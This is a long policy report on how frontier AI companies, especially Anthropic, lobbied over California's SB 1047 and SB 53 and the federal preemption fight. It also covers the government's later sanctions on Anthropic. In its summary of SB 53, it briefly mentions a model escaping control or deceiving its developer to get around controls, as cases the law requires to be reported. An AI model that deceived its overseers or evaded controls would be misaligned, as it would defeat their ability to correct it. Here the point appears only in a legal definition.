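# AI companies' lobbying for safety laws, the government hostility it met, and whether the law protects it

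## How AI companies try to shape the law, and who answers them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Since 2024 they have argued in state capitals and in Washington over safety laws, which require them to assess, disclose or limit severe risks from their models, such as help with building a bioweapon or mounting a large cyberattack. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, has taken an unusual position by endorsing some safety bills, asking for changes to others, drafting one of its own and paying to promote the cause in elections.

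Officials in Donald Trump's second administration openly distrusted this campaign. Then, in February 2026, the government barred Anthropic from federal work after a dispute over what the military could do with Claude. How far the lobbying explains that decision is an open question. Even if the government was punishing Anthropic for lobbying, the company would not necessarily win in court.

### The means of influence

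Registered lobbying is the best-documented way that AI companies try to shape the law. Federal law requires companies that pay people to lobby lawmakers or officials to report each quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised. According to Axios (2025), Anthropic lobbied in the second quarter of 2025 on the AI provisions of that year's reconciliation bill (a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority), as well as on export controls and competition with China. The reports list subjects and bills but not the company's position on them.

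A letter or public endorsement shows which side a company is on. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill on transparency for frontier developers. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, calls SB 53 far weaker than the safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, and considers the endorsement good publicity. The endorsement still helped the bill's sponsor, who could cite it in reply to complaints that the industry could not operate under the rules.

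AI companies sometimes draft bills and give them to legislators. In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal safety law among a few congressional offices, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The public learned of the text because the news outlet Politico obtained a confidential copy.

Public essays address voters, journalists and other people in the industry rather than legislators. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in October 2025, writing that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Opponents can also quote such essays. Lee (2025) recounts in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the White House AI adviser quoted Clark's essay in the post that accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

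The last and by far the most expensive means is election spending. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), companies may spend without limit on elections as long as they do not give to the candidates themselves. The money usually goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates, or through "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers and a few executives and investors gave over $180 million to such groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Anthropic gave $40 million of it, in two payments, to Public First Action, which favours regulation (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million of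 his own to a super PAC with similar aims (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

### What the companies spend on federal lobbying

Meta spends far more on lobbying than Anthropic or OpenAI, and Anthropic spends more than OpenAI. In the table below, the first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and, for Meta, from Fortune (2026). The second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

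| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | joint total only |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | joint total only |
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |

The joint total comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog group POGO. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 23% more than in the quarter before. That growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but other reports limit the total to roughly $5.1 million, because Anthropic and OpenAI spent $3.17 million between them and Stan reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. POGO probably counts spending more broadly, and its figure is a better guide to the trend than to the amount.

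Anthropic spent $360,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and more than five times as much in the second quarter of 2026. It spent over $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, already above the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article on that year's filings.

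These totals are a poor measure of lobbying on safety laws. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying covered AI safety standards, but also export controls, cybersecurity, Pentagon procurement and AI in health care, so it spent at most $1.97 million that quarter lobbying Washington about safety legislation. The federal reports also omit lobbying of state legislatures and election money, such as Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action, which is about eleven times what it reported for lobbying in the first half of the year.

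Anthropic's election gift did not go to the side opposing regulation, so it is an exception to a common complaint. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That may well be true of most of the lobbying money.

### Why the states became the main arena

The United States has no national law on AI safety. The American Action Forum, a nonprofit, counted at least 99 bills relating to AI in the current Congress and classed about half of them as aimed at mitigating harms. But few bills on any subject pass both chambers, and state legislatures move faster. The most important fights over safety legislation took place in California, New York and Illinois. California matters most because several of the leading developers have their headquarters there and no developer wants to withdraw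 from its market. When a large state requires a company to publish a safety plan, the plan is in effect published for the whole country.

Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz object that fifty state legislatures will impose conflicting duties. They and others have sought preemption, which means displacing state law with federal law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress may also bar states from regulating a whole subject.

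Congress can preempt state AI rules by replacing them with a national standard, which may be stricter or looser, or by forbidding them and putting nothing in their place. In the first half of 2025 Congress weighed a long ban on state AI regulation, and Minkin's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* describes the large technology companies as heavily behind the ban. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against those companies, lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among the firms that want blanket preemption. But a company that supports preemption does not necessarily oppose safety law. The draft that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would have set federal rules and displaced some state ones, including SB 53, which the company had endorsed a year earlier.

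Critics of Anthropic's campaign usually call it regulatory capture, which is when regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates. For example, a large company may support rules that it can easily afford to follow but its smaller rivals cannot.

James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, shares the suspicion but rejects the term, arguing that industry does not need to capture rules it created. Both are claims about motive and effect, but a company's support for a bill does not show whether it is acting from self-interest or sincere concern. The text of each bill is better evidence, especially its thresholds, because a law that exempts small developers does not burden them much, whatever its sponsors wanted.

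### Who answers the companies

State legislators write most of the safety bills, and governors sign, weaken or veto them. A developer that wants a change usually has to persuade one sponsor and one governor's office, which is part of why letters influence state law.

The White House AI adviser speaks for the president on AI policy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, held that post in 2025 and became the most prominent critic of Anthropic's lobbying. The adviser cannot make or repeal laws; Congress can, and only Congress can pass a statute that preempts state laws. The president can order federal agencies to challenge state laws in court or to attach conditions to grants, but an executive order does not cancel a state law.

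The Pentagon buys AI models, negotiates the terms of use, and can exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Two other agencies have direct power over the companies. The Commerce Department controls exports, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates unfair or deceptive business practices. The courts decide whether any of these bodies went beyond the law.

In October 2026 Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to assess the risks and opportunities of AI. Lau and colleagues note that its vice chairs include Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman. At the time, Anthropic was in litigation with the Defense Department and under investigation by the FTC.

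### Criticism, adverse policy and sanctions

People use "hostility" for three different things the government has done, and the differences matter in court.

Criticism by officials is the mildest form of government hostility. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", and Trump called it an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". Such words can hurt a business, but officials may argue for their policies and against their opponents. Harsh words alone will rarely support a lawsuit, though a threat to use government power against a company for its speech may.

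Adverse policy means that the government adopts rules a company lobbied against or blocks rules the company wanted. A federal ban on state AI laws would defeat much of Anthropic's work in the states, but it would apply to every developer alike, so losing that argument would be ordinary politics. Someone may still challenge the policy on other grounds, for example by arguing that an agency lacked the authority to adopt it.

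Of the three, sanctions on a named company most readily support a lawsuit, because they have an identifiable target, cause a loss that a court can measure and involve a decision that officials have to justify. In February 2026 the government barred Anthropic from federal work, and the Pentagon issued a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets it exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on national security grounds. These actions followed a dispute over two contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

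Some government actions are hard to classify as either policy or punishment. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company's models were unavailable while it negotiated. The controls look like punishment, but OpenAI also faced government delays to a new model around that time, and the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. This suggests that safety or security concerns were at least part of the reason for them. The FTC's subpoenas of October 2026 are similarly hard to classify. They went to both OpenAI and Anthropic and asked about recent security incidents at each, though the agency later also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

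Anthropic expected trouble of this kind and warned investors about it in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned sale of shares to the public. It said its positions on AI regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Lawyers routinely list anything in these filings that might later disappoint shareholders. The warning shows that Anthropic thought the risk real enough to disclose, but it doesn't prove anything about why any official acted.

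The complaint is legally a retaliation claim, a lawsuit alleging that the government punished someone for exercising a constitutional right. The rights here come from the First Amendment. Its Speech Clause forbids the government to restrict or punish most expression, including by companies, so it covers essays, endorsements and much election spending. Its Petition Clause guarantees the right to ask the government for redress, which includes lobbying. A company that sues must therefore say which of its acts the government punished. This is awkward for Anthropic because it lobbied for safety laws, criticised policy in public and refused contract terms within a few months, and the law may not treat refusing to sell on a customer's terms as speech.

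### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill on severe risks from AI.
- July 2025: The US Senate strips a proposed ban on state AI regulation from the reconciliation bill.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, with Anthropic's endorsement.
- October 2025: Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture.
- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws, and New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a state safety law.
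- February 2026: The government bars Anthropic from federal work after the dispute over military use of Claude.
- March and April 2026: Anthropic sues. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocks the sanctions, while an appeals court in Washington declines to suspend part of the designation.
- June 2026: The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic, which it lifts by mid-July.
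- October 2026: Anthropic's draft federal bill leaks, and the FTC sends subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI.
- November 2026: Voters elect a new Congress, after a campaign in which AI money backed both sides of the argument over regulation.

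## California's two safety bills: SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025

State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both of California's bills on severe AI risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable care that their models did not cause a catastrophe. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish how they manage that risk and to keep to what they publish. Many of the companies' letters about SB 1047 are public, so readers can compare what the companies asked for with what the legislature passed.

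### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further, came under the bill only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

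The bill covered mass casualties caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a loosely supervised model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill also included other harms of similar gravity.

Starting before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a "safety and security protocol" explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, not those other people had downloaded. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause one of the listed harms, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable.

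From 2026, SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor each year and send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

The most disputed question was what the state could do before any harm occurred. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For the cheapest covered model, the limits were about $10 million and $30 million. But the penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In other cases, the attorney general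 could still ask a court to order a developer to comply.

Under the bill, courts judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would also have had to consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' protocols. A developer with a weak protocol would therefore have been in a worse legal position after a disaster.

### Anthropic's two letters

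On 23 July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee, under the heading "support if amended". Anthropic did not support SB 1047 in its current form, but promised to support it if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed. It said that it "may or may not" support the bill with only some of them.

Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials who wrote detailed rules would probably get them wrong. As evidence, it cited its own safety policy. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, but they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product.

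Anthropic proposed replacing rules enforced in advance with what it called deterrence. Each developer would publish a safety plan, and the state would punish lies about the plan but would not regulate its content. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic described this shared liability as the core of its proposal. It argued that an AI developer, unlike a laptop maker, can train its product to refuse to help a terrorist.

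Deterrence works less well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Wiener wanted firm duties for a different reason. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes him as saying that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face.

The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. The table below compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text.

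| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | Result in the final SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, allow enforcement only over missing plans, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Partly met: penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but court orders did not |
| Make the quality of the safety plan count when courts judge reasonable care | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a planned new regulator | Met, though another state agency took over some of its powers |
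| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | Met |
| Remove a section on uniform pricing of computing and models | Met |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Refused |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections and drop contractors from them | Refused |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report an incident | Refused |
| Remove the catch-all clause from the list of harms | Refused |

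Others also wanted some of these changes, so Anthropic was not solely responsible for them. But in a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, Wiener said that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company, though not all. The legislature also lowered the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe to "reasonable care" to avoid one.

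Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the new version was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Anthropic thought the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could go to court before any harm occurred, and that the state could issue binding rules for the auditors. It expected the burdens to be manageable if officials showed restraint.

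Qualified support is the most accurate description of Anthropic's position on SB 1047. Some accounts say it opposed the bill, which is fair only of its stance on the July version, and even then it offered terms on which it would change its mind. In late August it wrote to the governor that the bill was probably worth having, but did not ask him to sign it. The letter was of limited use to Wiener because the governor could cite its concerns to justify a veto as easily as he could cite its conclusion to justify signing.

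### The rest of the industry

OpenAI (2024) declared its opposition on the same day, in a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He argued that the risks in question, such as biological and nuclear weapons, were matters of national security that the federal government should handle. He also wrote that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the state board but objected to California being in charge of them, not to what they would do. His argument also depended on Congress acting, which it has not done.

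Meta objected to the bill's substance because it lets anyone download and modify its Llama models, and it feared that the law would hold it responsible for what people did with them. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a Meta executive's complaint that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Anthropic had made much the same point, that the science was immature, but drew a different conclusion. Google warned that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup, although a report carried by ThePrint attributes a similar warning to Meta.

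The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a legal critique on 2 August, before the amendments. It argued that the bill interfered with commerce between states, that the threat of perjury charges would frighten developers, and that the $100 million threshold would not protect startups. Its evidence on the last point was weak, because it cited startups that had raised more than $100 million from investors, not startups that had spent that much to train one model. It also said at least three existing models exceeded the bill's lower computing threshold, but the three it named came from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The firm made a stronger point when it noted that the computing used in training was growing about fourfold a year, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would soon cover many more models. The cost threshold would have slowed that expansion but might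 not have stopped it.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, broke with most of the industry. In a post on 26 August, he called it "a tough call" but said California should probably pass SB 1047, citing the risk to the public and his long-standing support for regulating AI (Fortune, 2024).

Researchers were also divided over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, supported it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. Eight California members of the House, all Democrats, sided with the companies. On the day the committee amended the bill, they wrote to Newsom urging him to veto it if it reached him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

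### Why Newsom vetoed it

In a message to the state senate on 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost rather than by the danger they posed. He wrote that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, without considering whether they involved critical decisions or sensitive data.

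Newsom did not accept OpenAI's argument that states should leave the subject to the federal government. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting people. He wanted a law based on more evidence. On the day of the veto, he announced that he had enlisted AI experts to advise the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

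Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with his signing SB 53 a year later. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, so it also leaves out small models. But it demands less of large developers, which suggests that he cared more about how much a bill required than about which models it covered, though his veto message stressed the latter. He opened that message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

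### What SB 53 requires

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. Newsom's experts published their report while the legislature was considering the bill, and Wiener presented the final version as putting their recommendations into law. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the demanding duties apply to large frontier developers.

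Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, responds to the results, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages risk from models it uses only internally. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

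The law lets each developer decide how strict its framework is. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making an important change, publish the new version with a justification. It can therefore weaken promises it finds too expensive, as long as it does so publicly.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, and a large one must add summaries of its risk assessments. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, but the public does not see those summaries.

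Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow enough that a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. No injury is required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

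The whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to certain people within the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

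A large developer that breaks its own framework, misleads the public about it or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for most frontier companies it is a far smaller share. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish reports and disclose incidents.

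### What the companies wanted from SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, a month before the White House attacked the company's lobbying. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill. Anthropic (2025) repeated that it would prefer federal rules but argued that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It praised the bill for requiring disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It said that it and several rivals already did most of what the bill required. It argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure, and that a legal duty would remove that temptation for all of them.

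That argument is reasonable, and it also suited the company, because a law that requires what a firm already does costs it little and makes less careful rivals do the same. But the revenue threshold exempts small competitors from the heaviest duties.

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements. The final law grants a small part of this: it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict. The provision does not cover safety frameworks or recognise European rules. Meta was vaguer in public. Its spokesman called the bill a step in the right direction but said it could be improved.

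### OpenAI's subpoenas

In the weeks before the final votes on SB 53, OpenAI was also using its lawsuit with Musk to demand documents from several nonprofits that had criticised it. One of them was Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that had sponsored both bills. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in a series of posts in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home one evening in August with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics while the bill was pending.

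Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a more conventional business, and Encode had filed a brief on his side. Kwon, replying for OpenAI, said the filing raised fair questions about who was funding Encode and whether it was coordinating with Musk. He described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode and had no part in its work.

OpenAI's explanation accounts for only some of its demands. A company may reasonably ask whether an opponent in court is paying the groups that support him, but messages to legislators about a safety bill have little bearing on that question. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great". Still, several of the other nonprofits had mainly campaigned against the restructuring, so SB 53 was probably not the reason for the subpoenas as a whole.

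### The two bills compared

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow a plan that meets a standard of reasonable care | Publish and follow a plan whose strictness the company chooses |
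| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release, but large developers publish a summary of the risks |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down all copies it controls | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including thefts and failures that only raise the risk | Within 15 days, mostly for incidents that cause harm |
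| Whistleblowers | All employees, including those of contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents |
| Cloud companies | Must check the identity of large customers | No such duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, but only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no harm required |

SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have in almost every respect, but it allows penalties earlier. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own safety plan before anyone has been harmed. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine before harm occurred only if the danger was imminent.

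### Did lobbying weaken the law or make it possible?

The documents strongly support the claim that lobbying weakened the law. The August 2024 amendments match several of Anthropic's requests, and Wiener acknowledged the connection. SB 53 then gave the company much of what he had refused it the year before. Its 15-day deadline for incident reports is exactly what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. It omits the identity checks on cloud customers and the catch-all clause, and its whistleblower protections are narrower. KQED made the same judgement in the title *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

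But the law is also weaker than Anthropic had wanted in 2024. It has no counterpart to the shared liability that was central to the company's proposal. Amodei warned Newsom in August 2024 that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 goes slightly further than transparency, since it fines companies that break their own promises, but it does not penalise them for promising little. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it listed three improvements it still wanted, none of which involved liability: a better way to choose which models to cover, more detail about tests, and power for regulators to update the rules.

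Not every change to SB 53 favored the industry. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier version that set the threshold for catastrophic risk at 100 deaths or serious injuries, which the final law lowered to 50. However, the final law dropped that version's requirement for outside audits starting in 2030.

The claim that lobbying made a law possible is harder to test. If it means that concessions won over legislators, the votes offer little support. The state senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May 2024, before the concessions to Anthropic, and by 29 to 9 in August, after them. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the senate passed the much lighter SB 53 by 29 to 8. The legislature was willing to pass either bill, and the governor was the only obstacle.

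Newsom rejected SB 1047, a demanding bill that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed, even though Anthropic had told him it was probably worth having. He signed SB 53, a lighter bill that his own experts had helped to shape, that Anthropic had endorsed and that its rivals fought much less hard. The experts' report may have mattered more to him than any company's letter. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the Assembly's last amendments and five days before the final vote, so the endorsement itself cannot have changed the text. Its value was probably political, because it let Newsom sign without seeming to act against the whole industry.

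Lobbying therefore probably helped produce a law, but mainly by reducing its requirements to what Newsom would accept. The companies that fought SB 1047 were part of the reason he would not accept more. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's audits, shutdown duty and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but it does require companies to publish safety plans, which the attorney general can enforce. Brookings calls it the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems.

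## The fight over blocking state AI laws, and the charge of regulatory capture

While California's legislators were working on SB 53, Congress came close to making such laws unenforceable. In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a reconciliation bill with a moratorium that would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing rules aimed specifically at AI for ten years. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, backed the moratorium and Anthropic opposed it. It did not become law. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture that October, after the two had already taken opposite sides on whether states could regulate AI.

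### The ten-year moratorium

Congress has displaced state laws before, as with national food labelling standards in 1990, but it has normally replaced them with federal rules, which the moratorium did not do. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea to a May 2024 blog post by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. Thierer proposed a pause on regulation as a "learning period".

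AI companies began to push for preemption in early 2025, when the White House invited comments on its planned AI policy. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all asked for federal law to override state AI laws, though OpenAI wanted the national framework to be "purely voluntary". TechNet, a trade association, suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Anthropic belongs to TechNet, but its own comments did not mention preemption.

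In the Senate, the moratorium could pass by a simple majority only if it counted as a budget measure. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied it to $500 million in new broadband grants. A state that took any of the new money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws and would have risked losing its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme. The Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on such questions, accepted the moratorium as a budget measure, which surprised lobbyists working against it.

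The condition would have put the most pressure on poor, rural states. Obsolete calculates that Montana's broadband money equals 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York. California and New York, the states most likely to pass safety laws, could have turned down the new grants and kept their laws, so the final version of the moratorium might not have stopped the states it mainly targeted.

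Most of the large companies lobbied for the moratorium anyway. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, summarising a Financial Times report, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta among the firms whose lobbyists pressed the Senate. The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and both Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser, supported it. A technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the idea came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the bigger companies all wanted it but worried that asking for it outright would look greedy.

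The opposition was broader, and its members had less in common. It included dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general, the right-wing House Freedom Caucus, Democrats in both chambers and more than 140 civil society groups. Some wanted to protect children, some disliked favours for large technology companies, some thought Washington should leave the states alone, and few were mainly concerned with catastrophic risk.

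### Amodei's argument against it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, broke with his peers in a New York Times essay in early June. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him as calling the motives for the moratorium "understandable" but the moratorium itself "far too blunt an instrument". He believed AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, so he considered a ten-year ban on state action reckless unless Congress had its own plan.

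Amodei instead asked Congress for a transparency standard. Developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and disclose what they had done to make a model safe before releasing it. In the meantime, states could pass narrow transparency laws, which the federal standard could later supersede. He therefore accepted preemption of state laws, as long as Congress replaced them with a federal standard.

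Free-market critics thought Amodei was naive, or worse. In Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, objected that the leading state proposals went far beyond transparency and included audits, liability and even criminal penalties. That was true of some bills but not of SB 53. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, another libertarian group, argued that fifty separate transparency laws would also be a burden, but he called national transparency rules "absolutely the way to go". He and Amodei wanted much the same law from Congress but disagreed about what states should do in the meantime.

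### The vote of 99 to 1

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, nearly saved the moratorium. In the last days of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and to exempt laws on subjects such as child safety online and the use of a person's voice or likeness. But an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and it was unclear how courts would interpret that phrase.

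The deal collapsed during the all-night session on the bill. Blackburn joined Democrats in proposing to remove the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate agreed, 99 to 1. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, so Cruz voted to remove his own provision.

The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters had little reason to go on record for it. Anthropic's part in the defeat was probably small. A united Democratic caucus needed four Republicans to remove the provision, and the Republicans who had spoken against it were already concerned about children, states' rights and favours to Big Tech, so they didn't need Amodei to persuade them. His essay mattered more for Anthropic's relations with the White House, because it publicly set a leading developer against a policy that the president's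 AI adviser wanted.

### Preemption by executive order

Republicans in Congress were circulating new preemption language by November, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported. Trump did not wait for them. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". The order cannot cancel a state law, so it uses the powers that federal agencies already have:

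- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
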